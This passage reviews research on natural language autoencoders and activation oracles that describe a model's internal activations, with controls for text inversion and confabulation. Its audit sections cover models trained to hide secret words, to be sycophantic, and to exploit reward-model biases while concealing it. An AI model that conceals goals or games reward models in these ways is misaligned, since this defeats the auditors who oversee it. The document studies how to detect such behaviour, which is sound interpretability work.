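Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a warm start, a round of supervised training. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each text up to the cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

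For these summaries, the researchers told Claude to list the features a language model would use to predict the next words, and to concentrate on what such a model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text was cut off. One passage, about a purge at the Korean royal court, stopped mid-name at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary said that the name had to be completed as "Joseon", that the style was that of a formal chronicle, and that quoted dialogue was likely to follow. Claude had only the text, not the activation, so these were sensible inferences about what a text predictor would need rather than observations of the target.

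The researchers acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mainly ordinary documents for the warm start, because with chat transcripts Claude would also have had to guess an assistant's thoughts. They did not carefully study whether this helped.

#### The loss and the fraction of variance explained

After the warm start, the two halves train together. For an activation h, the verbalizer writes a text, and the reconstructor turns the text into an estimate ĥ. Training tries to lower the loss L, which is the average squared error over many activations and texts:

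L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The error for one activation is the sum of the squared differences between each number in the original and the matching number in the estimate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 before calculating the error.

The loss is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on how much activations vary in the first place. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares it with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

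FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose a layer can produce only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally often. Their average is (0.5, 0.5). Guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 each time. Now suppose the reconstructor estimates (0.75, 0.25) for the first and (0.25, 0.75) for the second. The squared error is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 each time, so the FVE is 1 − 0.125/0.5 = 0.75.

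These estimates are only halfway from the average to the right answer. Because the errors are squared, going halfway removes three-quarters of the loss. Estimates of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), a fifth of the way, would give an FVE of 0.36. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the errors don't shrink so evenly, but an FVE of 0.75 still doesn't mean that three-quarters of an explanation's claims are right.

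#### Reinforcement learning

The reconstructor can be trained directly on the loss, through small adjustments that bring its estimates closer to the original activations. This doesn't work for the verbalizer because its output is a series of separate word choices, with no smooth path through them from the error back to its settings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train it by reinforcement learning. In their open models, the verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation, and a text gets a higher reward when its reconstruction error is lower. Training then makes the texts that scored better than others in the group more likely, and those that scored worse less likely.

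*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a version built on the open model Qwen3-8B. The warm start used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at five positions in each of 100,000 documents. Reinforcement learning then ran for 500 rounds, each with 256 activations and eight texts per activation.

The reward alone would let the verbalizer drift back into a private code, so training also penalizes it for moving away from its starting style. Šekrst and Geld explain that the penalty measures how far the verbalizer's next-word probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start. Training has to balance better reconstructions against this drift. The penalty helps keep the text readable, but it also favours keeping whatever else the verbalizer picked up from Claude. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that Claude's layout of short paragraphs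 with bold topic headings lasts throughout training.

The warm start typically gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 processors. Gains slow as training goes on, with each doubling of the number of steps adding about the same amount. The FVE is most useful for tracking one system as it trains, and a high value does not by itself show that the text is true.

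Bazzani and Mossing point out that an explainer can earn a high reward by copying the source text, because a copy of the target model will produce similar activations when it processes the same words. They trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each source text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find sentences from the source in some explanations, but wholesale copying is impossible in their setup because explanations are under 500 tokens and the source texts can be longer.

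#### An independent version

Chalnev independently arrived at much the same design, described in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, an interim report on Qwen3-8B. The main difference is the warm start, which used about 50,000 examples of the kind used to train activation oracles (a mixture of questions about behaviour and prediction of nearby words) instead of summaries by Claude. Chalnev's penalty also differs, measuring drift from the original model rather than from the warmed-up one.

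Outputs from the version that never used summaries written by Claude tended to keep the structure of a situation and change its details. For example, one text has Alice giving apples to Bob, but its description has Sarah giving away marbles. So Claude's summaries can't be the only cause of invented details.

### Openings for invention

In every training method that starts from a language model, the explainer's own knowledge can enter its descriptions. The explainer can also infer something the target didn't. An Anthropic post about activation oracles describes a target that represents several facts about a user but hasn't combined them. An oracle trained to predict demographics might combine them and answer that the user is Irish. Chalnev raises the same concern about mathematics, where an explainer that can recover the problem from the activation may solve it itself while writing the description.

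Questions give an oracle more information to use in its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. One of their examples compares "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which already contains a possible reason. Some questions also don't allow "I don't know" as an answer. Karvonen and colleagues told the oracle to answer only "Male" or "Female" when asked what gender a target associated with its user, so an oracle that recovered nothing would still be right about half the time.

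An autoencoder's verbalizer isn't asked a question, but the format it first learns also pressures it to say more than the activation supports. Claude's summaries listed four or five features of every text and could include quotations, since Claude could read the text. The verbalizer learned to write in the same format from a single activation. If that activation supports only two observations, the verbalizer needs two or three more to match the format, and any quotation requires exact words that the activation may not contain.

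The later reward does not correct this, because it depends only on the reconstruction, not on whether claims are true. (Bazzani and Mossing try changing the recipe by adding a reward for accurate claims.) An invented name may reduce the verbalizer's reward only slightly. The reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's own texts, so if the names in them are usually wrong, it can lower its squared error by relying on them less. It can learn to treat "Sarah" as meaning "some female character". The wrong name then doesn't harm the reconstruction, so the reward does not discourage the verbalizer from including it.

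Neither main recipe rewards an explainer for admitting that it cannot tell. Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracle frequently answers even when its confidence is low, because it was "not trained to express uncertainty". If an autoencoder's verbalizer wrote "I cannot tell" for every activation, the reconstructor could do no better than guess the average, and the FVE would be zero. A vague but informative phrase, such as "a surname I can't make out", might score as well as an invented surname, but the verbalizer has few examples of such phrases to learn from. The instructions for Claude's summaries invited words like "often" and "typically", but these were meant to express doubt about what came next in the text, not about what an activation contained.

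In Chalnev's arithmetic test, the target received problems such as "4 * 7 =", and the explainer described the activation just before the answer. The explainer mostly wrote numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the problem was. On 50 problems with two-digit answers, it never gave the exact answer, although a probe trained on activations from the same position identified the answer's first digit every time.

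## Would the explainer say the same without the activations?

Chalnev's explainer wrote much the same numbers for every sum, so the activations can't have had much influence on that part of its output. Usually the problem is harder to see, because a language model's guesses vary with the question and often turn out right. Researchers can test for it by running the explainer without inserting any activations, or by giving an ordinary language model the text that the target processed and asking it the same questions.

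If an oracle answers equally well without activations, its answers came from the question and its own knowledge. If it does worse without them, but with them does no better than a model given the text, the activations contributed something, though perhaps only the text itself. Text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the text from the activations and answers from that, would produce this second pattern. Its claims would be grounded in the activations but contain no information beyond what the text provides.

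### Answering from the text

Li and colleagues ran the text-only control on their six types of simple fact, a benchmark that earlier studies had used to show that explainers work. The target processes a text about a subject, such as the United States, and the explainer must name the fact, such as the dollar, from the activations. In the control, an untuned copy of the same model received the text and the question as an ordinary prompt.

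The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the six types. LatentQA-style tuning is the question-and-answer training that Pan and colleagues introduced.

| Method | What it receives | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA-style tuning | One layer's activations for every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | A single activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

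The scoring probably favoured the explainers. Patchscopes got one attempt for each layer where the activation could be inserted, and one correct attempt was enough for the answer to count as correct. The right word also had to appear within the first 20 tokens, which penalises an untuned chat model that starts with a preamble.

For Llama, the tuned explainer and the text-only model have equal averages, but their scores differ by type of question. The explainer scored higher on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and playing positions (0.66 against 0.59), and lower on which country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58). Its higher scores on athletes may come from useful information in the activations, or just from having learned to give short answers.

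An explainer doesn't have the text, so Li and colleagues tested whether the text could be recovered from the activations. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from Llama's activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstruction, without any activations, to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it the benchmark's questions. When the reconstruction drew on the activations for every token, it was close to the original, and Llama's answers again averaged 0.64. Llama's answers were better than the tuned explainer's on foods, worse on the two athlete questions and about the same on the rest.

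Reconstructions from a single activation were much rougher. With the better of two reconstruction models, Llama's answers beat Patchscopes on currencies, foods and companies' products but did much worse on athletes and constellations. Much of Patchscopes' advantage came from its many attempts. When Li and colleagues limited it to one attempt, at layer 15, it scored below 0.2 on every type of fact, and inversion did better on nearly all of them.

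So a system that passes on only text can match the tuned explainer, and a high score on this benchmark isn't evidence of privileged information. This doesn't show that the explainer worked by inversion. Llama may already have retrieved "dollar" by layer 15, and the explainer may have read it directly from that layer. As with Alice's home country, we can't distinguish the two possibilities because both models know the fact. Li and colleagues' other dataset, PersonaQA, addresses this by giving the target facts about invented people that the explainer has never learned.

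### Questions the text cannot answer

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) looked for questions that recovering the nearby text would not help an oracle answer. Their paper, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, is the full account of the study that attributed many of the oracles' successes to text inversion. They used the public oracles for Qwen3, mostly the 32-billion-parameter version.

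In one task, the oracle received activations from just before Qwen answered an arithmetic problem and had to predict Qwen's answer. It kept saying 10 or 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. Most of the problems were long nested expressions that Qwen had no room to work out, so the right answer may not have been in the activations. But the oracle gave the same numbers even for 1 + 1. Jakkli and colleagues note that the right number may have ranked high among the oracle's candidate answers, though they did not check this rigorously.

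Another task kept the words the same and changed the information the target had. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of puzzles, one complete and one missing a key fact. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its area. They took 54 bland phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from Qwen's reasoning about the complete puzzles and spliced them into its reasoning about the incomplete ones. The oracle then received activations for the same phrases both from contexts where Qwen had all the information it needed and from contexts where its reasoning showed clear confusion about what was missing.

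The oracle gave the same answer about whether the model was missing information in 53 of 54 cases, regardless of whether the puzzle was complete. It answered yes for 59% of the phrases when the puzzle was complete and 57% when it was incomplete. The rate rose to 78% when the phrases came from Qwen's own reasoning about the incomplete puzzles, but those phrases used different words, which could explain the increase. The oracle correctly named the missing fact at most once.

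This is the cleanest of the tests because nothing in the spliced words could reveal the answer. Its weakness is that Qwen may have been confused overall without the confusion showing up in the activations for every bland phrase. If a probe could tell the two sets of activations apart, that would show the oracle had missed information they contained.

The remaining task of this kind was detecting sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to suit the user. Jakkli and colleagues found about 200 prompts where a hint about the user's opinion reliably flipped Qwen's moral verdict. Qwen's written reasoning then justified the new verdict without mentioning the user. They tested the oracle on ten prompts with the hint and ten without.

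They measured success by AUC, the chance that the oracle scores a randomly chosen sycophantic reply higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. With activations from the whole reply, the oracle reached 0.60 (the study's summary gives about 0.55), which could easily be luck because there were only 20 prompts. A probe reached 0.77, but it was tested on the examples it had trained on, so that figure is probably too high.

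*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) disputes the sycophancy result. It reports that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On its own sycophancy task, the original oracle got 50% of answers right, but comparing how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" gave an AUC of 0.83. This is a good reason to avoid using accuracy, but it doesn't explain the earlier result, which was already an AUC. The disagreement more likely comes from differences in the prompts, the models or the activations supplied. An AUC of 0.83 shows that an oracle can detect sycophancy, but not that it needs the activations to do so.

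#### How much text should the control get?

Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle why Qwen was about to backtrack, using 2,300 points where its reasoning changed direction with a word like "Wait". About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

The oracle was compared with a language model that saw only text. The language model got none of 181 cases right when it saw just the few words the activations came from, and 51 when it also saw the user's prompt. The first control is too weak, because an activation can carry information from everything that came before it. A fair control would include all the preceding text.

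Bauer and colleagues compared an oracle given Qwen3-8B's activations with Qwen3-8B itself given the full text. The oracle's explanations of backtracking averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it had only the last activation. With the last 50, they averaged 2.10, which was higher than Qwen3-8B's score. The two scored about the same when the oracle had about 20 activations. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which an oracle beats a reader of the same size that has all the text the target had read.

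### An oracle with nothing to read

Qwen3 contains a good deal of information about subjects that the Chinese government censors, but it often refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. Jakkli and colleagues hoped an oracle could extract that information. They asked about the persecution of Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square killings and the detention of Uyghurs.

The oracle detected censorship in five of nine checks with activations and in seven without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation detected it in five, and on two of the subjects it gave more detail about what was being withheld than the oracle did with activations.

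The oracle is a copy of Qwen, so it has its own knowledge of what happened in 1989. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that its training also made it censor less than the model it describes. Nine checks are far too few to conclude that activations made the oracle worse, but they show that a correct answer about Tiananmen Square can't be assumed to come from Qwen's activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version, recommends a run without activations as a standard check.

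Removing the activations works better as a check on oracles than on autoencoders. An oracle still has a question to answer, but an autoencoder's verbalizer would have to describe an ordinary placeholder, which it was never trained to do. Swapping in another text's activation, as in the rejection-letter example, is probably a better test for the verbalizer because it still receives a normal input.

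The comparison with ordinary Qwen has another flaw. The oracle had extra training and Qwen didn't, so any difference between them could come from the training rather than the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried to control for this by training another copy of Qwen on the same tasks, giving it the text up to the same point instead of the activations. It did about as well as the oracle. They mention this only in a footnote, because they ran the comparison once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence.

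Even a firm finding that the twin matched the oracle would not mean that the activations were uninformative, because the twin is also a copy of the target and can compute much the same activations for itself as it processes the text. Bauer and colleagues say that an oracle would still be useful for finding out whether a particular activation contains certain information, or for auditing a different model. But it wouldn't be a better monitor than a model that reads the transcript.

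### A target that has learned nothing

Another control keeps the activations but removes everything the target has learned, by replacing its learned weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues used it in 2018 to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. Some popular methods still produced much the same maps, which therefore could hardly have been showing what the classifier had learned.

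Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and made scrambled versions by replacing the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They trained autoencoders on both kinds of model, had a language model label 100 components of each autoencoder, and measured how well each label identified the tokens on which its component was active.

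For the largest model, the scores for the trained and scrambled versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave every token a new set of random numbers each time it appeared.

The scrambled networks may have done so well because random weights don't erase a word's identity. A component can still respond reliably to "stop", and a label describing that response is correct even though it has nothing to do with anything the network learned. Most components in the scrambled networks responded to one or a few tokens, while components in the later layers of the trained networks were less tied to particular tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The labels' scores did not reflect this difference. They distinguished trained from scrambled networks better in the smallest models, where the scrambled versions scored clearly lower.

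Heap and colleagues tested labels for components, not the output of a trained explainer, but the same thing would probably happen with one. An explainer trained on a scrambled target's activations could still recover many of the input words and answer questions about them from its own knowledge. Its score would be a useful baseline, because the target would have no knowledge or reasoning for it to report.

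### Results that text inversion cannot explain

Jakkli and colleagues got their clearest positive result by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations to push it towards a concept. They steered Qwen towards pirates at increasing strengths. At 0.15, Qwen's reply to a question about its day was nearly identical to its normal one, and a language model that read the reply detected nothing unusual, but the oracle reported that Qwen was "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". At 0.5, Qwen wrote "Ahoy, matey!", and at 1.0 it produced only a string of fours and the oracle returned nothing.

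This test covered only one concept, and an artificial push that moves every activation in the same direction may be unusually easy to detect. Still, the text-only reader had no way to detect the push at the lower strength.

Their other positive results are harder to interpret. The oracle was better at predicting the next and previous tokens in Qwen's reasoning than a language model that saw only the tokens the activations came from. The gap was much larger for previous tokens, with a score of 0.45 against 0.20, where 1 is perfect. The activations clearly helped, but the task was only to recover text. On multiple-choice questions about why Qwen was changing course, the oracle got 66% right and a text-only model got 47%. There were 15 questions, so the difference is three answers.

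Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They tested three copies of each of four open models. Each model's copies had learned to hint at different secret words ("moon", "ship" and "snow") without ever saying them. The verbalizers came from autoencoders for the original models and had no further training on the copies.

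Four of the prompts asked for the secret without containing any of the three words, so all three copies of a model processed identical text. The copy's own word appeared in the explanations at 12% to 25% of token positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain this result, because the text and the verbalizer were the same for all three copies and only the activations differed. But the secret was missing from the explanations at three-quarters or more of the positions, so an auditor could have concluded very little from a single explanation that didn't mention it.

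### Weaker and stronger readers

The secret words were absent from the text. Bazzani and Mossing looked for a benefit in a less obvious case, where the text does contain the evidence but the target can't or won't report what it implies. They chose three attributes that should help a model predict a writer's next words but that a chat assistant has probably never learned to name:

- a blogger's age group, out of three
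- the period of a piece of prose, out of three between 1700 and 1920
- the native language of someone writing an essay in English, out of nine

Bazzani and Mossing discarded documents that stated or directly implied the answer, leaving about 850 to 1,000 for each attribute. They ran their autoencoder at four to eight random positions in each document and sampled eight explanations at each position. They then asked Qwen3-8B to name the attribute, once from the document and once from the explanations. They repeated this with 32 wordings of the request so that one badly phrased question wouldn't lower the text-only score.

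Qwen was more accurate with the explanations under almost every wording. This is the strongest evidence against the view that explainers only restate the input, because the control had the full input and still did worse. It fits the idea that Qwen's activations encode information that the Qwen assistant can't state when asked, for example, that an essay has the habits of a Thai speaker.

Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the documents. An essay by a Thai speaker, for example, contains plenty of evidence of the writer's first language in its grammar and word choice. Qwen benefits when an explanation states the conclusion, but Opus can mostly reach it unaided, so an explanation adds less. An explainer's advantage over the text therefore depends partly on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing accept that their test won't carry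 over to models as capable as Opus and suggest finding attributes that such models can't report.

However, a strong reader doesn't make the explainer redundant for every purpose. Opus can infer from the essay that the writer speaks Thai, but that doesn't show whether Qwen has inferred it too. An auditor who wants to know what a model has inferred about its users would still need evidence from the model itself.

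Some of the benefit may also come from how a stronger reader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, describes documents, and not from knowledge that Qwen had but couldn't express. The verbalizer may have learned to mention things like period and style from Claude's summaries during its warm start. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations rose sharply during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, after the warm start had ended. One could check this directly by training a copy of Qwen to write the same kind of description from the document and seeing whether those descriptions helped as much.

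The advantage of tools that read activations can disappear when a strong model reads the transcript. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave Opus 4.8 transcripts of a target model's unexpected behaviour and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. Opus did no better when it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. Results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

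Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also re-examined four published cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an explainer to work out why a model behaved oddly, including one in which the model replied in Russian to English prompts. They report that Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour alone. The people who wrote those descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier.

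They suggest a reason why explainers do well on secret words and add so little here. A secret added to a model by fine-tuning stands out in an explanation because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. When a model behaves oddly without having been deliberately trained to, the cause is usually some feature of the prompt, which a good reader can already see. The explanations tended to include both that feature and the behaviour, but almost never identified the feature as the cause.

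## What happens when researchers plant the answer in advance?

An explainer's output is hard to check when nobody knows what the target model has learned or what its aim is. Researchers can get around this by training the target on a made-up fact, a secret or a hidden aim. They then run an explainer on the target's activations and compare the output with what they planted. This gives them an independent record of the right answer, like the one Gazzaniga and LeDoux had in the split-brain experiment.

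Results can still be ambiguous when researchers plant the answer. A right answer is evidence that the explainer read the activations only if it could not have found the answer in the question, the input text or its own knowledge. A wrong answer counts against the explainer only if the target had learned the planted fact and the activations the explainer received contained it.

In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced FIND, a benchmark of functions that stand in for parts of a neural network. They built the functions themselves, so they knew exactly what each one did. A language model tried inputs on a function, looked at the outputs and wrote a description, which the researchers compared with the function's definition. The descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local details. The model saw only inputs and outputs, however, so FIND does not test explainers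 that receive activations.

### Mohammad Aziz of Pakistan, or of France

Li and colleagues made a dataset, PersonaQA, of 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They used language models to write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, then planted the facts in the target, a version of Llama, by training it on these texts. The explainer wasn't trained on the texts, and had only the LatentQA-style training in answering questions about activations.

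In the original version of the dataset, the facts follow stereotypes. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, likes biryani and Kashmiri chai, and his favourite sport is cricket. In the shuffled version he keeps his name but comes from France, likes Argentine barbecue and prefers skiing. The fictional version leaves him out because his name would suggest answers, and instead has people like Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, whose favourite sport is Zephyrball.

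For the test, the target processed the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the explainer had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for x". The sentence contains his name but none of the facts the explainer had to supply. An explainer that recovers only the name can guess Pakistan, which is right in the original version and wrong in the shuffled one. An explainer that recovers only "Gravos Brixuna" has almost no basis for a guess.

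The table shows the share of the tuned explainer's answers that were correct. Li and colleagues scored its answers about the shuffled people twice, once against the facts the target had learned and once against the stereotypes.

| Fact | Original people | Shuffled people, marked by what the target learned | Shuffled people, marked by stereotype | Fictional people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
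| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Music | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

When the target had learned that Aziz was French, the explainer still usually gave the country that his name suggests. Its accuracy on countries in the first column is therefore weak evidence that it could read the target's knowledge of these people. The gap between the original and shuffled versions was even larger with Ministral in place of Llama. That explainer named every country correctly in the original and only 1% in the shuffled version.

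Patchscopes also scored zero on the fictional people. On the shuffled people it got 24% of sports and 27% of board games right, but it again had many attempts at each question. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama the same number of attempts without any activations, and it got 19% right in both categories. There are few popular sports and board games, so repeated guessing explains most of the score.

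#### Did the activations contain the facts?

The target had learned much of the fictional material, so the explainer's zeros were not due to the target having learned nothing. When Li and colleagues gave the target openings of the form "x is from" or "x likes to", its token accuracy was 86% for countries and 50% for board games, while an untrained Llama scored zero on everything.

But the sentence "My name is Gravos Brixuna" contains no question about where he comes from. The target could have the answer in its weights without retrieving it while processing that sentence. If it didn't retrieve the answer, no explainer could have read it from the activations, and the best response would have been "I can't tell". The explainer also had to write names like "Veloria" that it had never seen. The zeros therefore show that the explainer could not report these facts under these conditions, but not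 where the process failed.

The shuffled results have another possible explanation. The target began as an ordinary Llama, so it presumably associated names like Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan before it learned that this one was French. Its activations may still have contained that association. If so, "Pakistan" would be wrong about what the target had learned but a fairly accurate report of something in the activation.

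#### When the explainer knows more than the target

Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement, which avoids both problems. They trained the explainer on the fictional world and used an ordinary Llama as the target. This Llama had never learned anything about the fictional people, so its activations could convey their names but not facts about them, and a faithful explainer should have scored zero.

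The tuned explainer got 12% of countries right, 45% of foods, and between 23% and 28% of the other facts. Patchscopes, which had many attempts, got between 24% and 50%. Some of these correct answers were probably guesses, because this larger version of the dataset had at most ten possible answers for each kind of fact. But whether the explainer guessed or remembered, it presented its own information as the target's.

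Li and colleagues also tested the explainer when both models had trained on the fictional world. The tuned explainer averaged 24% over the six facts, compared with 27% in the reverse test, when only the explainer had trained on that world. The two runs are not strictly comparable, because the explainer had trained on the people it was asked about only in the reverse test. Without that test, though, researchers could easily have mistaken 24% for modest success at reading the target's knowledge.

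In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues returned to simple facts about real things and planted a wrong answer in the question, for example that a country's official currency "must be" some other currency. Accuracy fell, more so for the tuned explainer than for Patchscopes. The explainer was more likely to reject a false answer about the United States than one about Ukraine. This suggests that it was checking the planted answer against its own knowledge, which is better for some countries than for others.

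The failure on PersonaQA may not apply to every explainer. Karvonen and colleagues report that their activation oracles, which had been trained on a wider mixture of tasks, recovered biographical facts that researchers had trained into a target and left out of its input. The reverse test would usefully add to results like these by measuring how often an explainer supplies such facts itself.

### Secret words

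PersonaQA covers facts that the target has no particular need to use. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues built models that have to use the information they hide. Each plays a version of the party game Taboo, giving clues to a secret word such as "gold" or "moon" without saying it. The word never appears in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the clues in them.

Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on 20 of these models, all made from Google's Gemma-2-9B. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma. The researchers gave each Taboo model a prompt meant to draw out its secret word, then gave the oracle the activations for all the prompt's tokens and asked it one question. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of the older interpretability methods.

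This is better evidence that the oracle reads the target's internal state than the first column of the PersonaQA table, because the input didn't contain the word and the oracle had no prior knowledge of which model was hiding which word. The task was probably easier than PersonaQA, since the oracle already knows the word "moon" and the prompts asked for the secret directly, which makes the target more likely to represent it. Even so, the oracle failed about four times in five, so an auditor with a single answer and no other evidence would have little reason to trust it.

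The same tests included two other kinds of secret. In one, the model had to follow an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as a constraint on how to reply, without revealing it. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. This result is weaker evidence about privileged information, because anyone who decoded the prompt could read the instruction. The other secret was the user's gender, which is easy to guess.

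On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracle matched or beat the best method that didn't use activations. That method made the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

When a question offers only two answers, the wording alone can push an oracle towards one of them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* therefore asks an oracle twice whether the target believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", reversing the options the second time. It compares how strongly the oracle favours each answer and averages the result over both orders. This controls for a tendency to choose whichever option comes last, but not for a tendency to choose the word "evaluation" in either position.

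Karvonen and colleagues used a different control for six models they had trained to give risky financial, medical or sporting advice. They ran each model and the original version of it on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and gave the oracle the difference. Subtraction removes much of what the two models share, including most of the information about the prompt. The oracle could often identify the area of bad advice, and it did about as well as a method designed for such comparisons. But the subtraction requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

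### An oracle that learned to miss the answer

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a secret-keeping model can make the oracle worse at reading that model, even if it could read the model without such training.

Researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B on Taboo, each with one of five secret words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book"). They trained separate oracles on activations from the original Qwen and from the Taboo models, using the same questions and answers each time. For a model hiding "leaf", they could compare oracles trained on the original Qwen, on a model hiding another word, and on a model hiding "leaf".

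The oracle from the original Qwen named the secret 94% of the time on models that gave helpful clues and had been trained only on Taboo. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. With near misses counted, such as a closely related word, the scores were 99%, 86% and 51%.

Training on any Taboo model made the oracle worse, especially at reporting that model's own secret. The pattern also appeared when one target had two secrets. When the target hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

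A plausible reason is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret. Throughout its training, the activations carried a trace of "leaf" whether the question was about sentiment, verb tense or the next few words. Since "leaf" was almost never the right answer, ignoring that trace would have improved the oracle's training score.

Evidence from inside the oracle fits this account. Bersia and Gaintseva fitted probes to the oracle's own late-layer activations, and the probes could still identify which secret the target had. But when they projected those activations onto the vocabulary, the right word often ranked poorly. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 partly restored the word's probability. The information seems to have reached the oracle but not its answer. The probes are weaker evidence than the layer experiment, because a probe may distinguish which trained model an activation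 came from without detecting the word itself.

The study covers one model family and five words, and the effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret, which were harder for all the oracles to read. But the study identifies a kind of error that a count of false claims would miss, because an oracle with a blind spot can give accurate answers about everything except what an auditor is looking for.

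An oracle trained on the original model avoids this blind spot but fits the altered model somewhat less well. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage and deception, uses such an oracle on models that have planted goals and deny them. The oracle was trained on the original Qwen3.6-27B and receives activations from every layer and position. The paper notes that the altered models' activations differ slightly from anything in the oracle's training data.

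### The invented Oxford study

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a more elaborate planted secret to test whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) could help with an audit. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training.

Researchers planted this aim in two stages. They first trained the model on documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to responses that advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

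The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded if it discovered that the odd behaviours all occurred because the target knew about these biases and was exploiting them. Anthropic reports that it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and without access to the target's training data. Without the NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

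In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the NLA on the reply, and the NLA described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". On some prompts the NLA named the Oxford study, even though its training text did not include the documents about that study.

But the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the starting weights "have implicit knowledge" of them. The NLA was therefore in much the same position as the PersonaQA explainer that had been trained on the fictional people. The verbalizer might have needed only a faint sign of something odd about a recipe to supply the reward-model biases and the Oxford study from its own weights.

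One result suggests that the weights were not the only source. An NLA trained on activations from a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. If the verbalizer could produce the answer from its own knowledge regardless of its input, the later-layer version should have mentioned reward models too. Previous research had also found features for reward-model bias at the earlier layer but not at the later one. Something in the earlier layer's activations therefore probably prompted the idea, though the verbalizer may have supplied the details.

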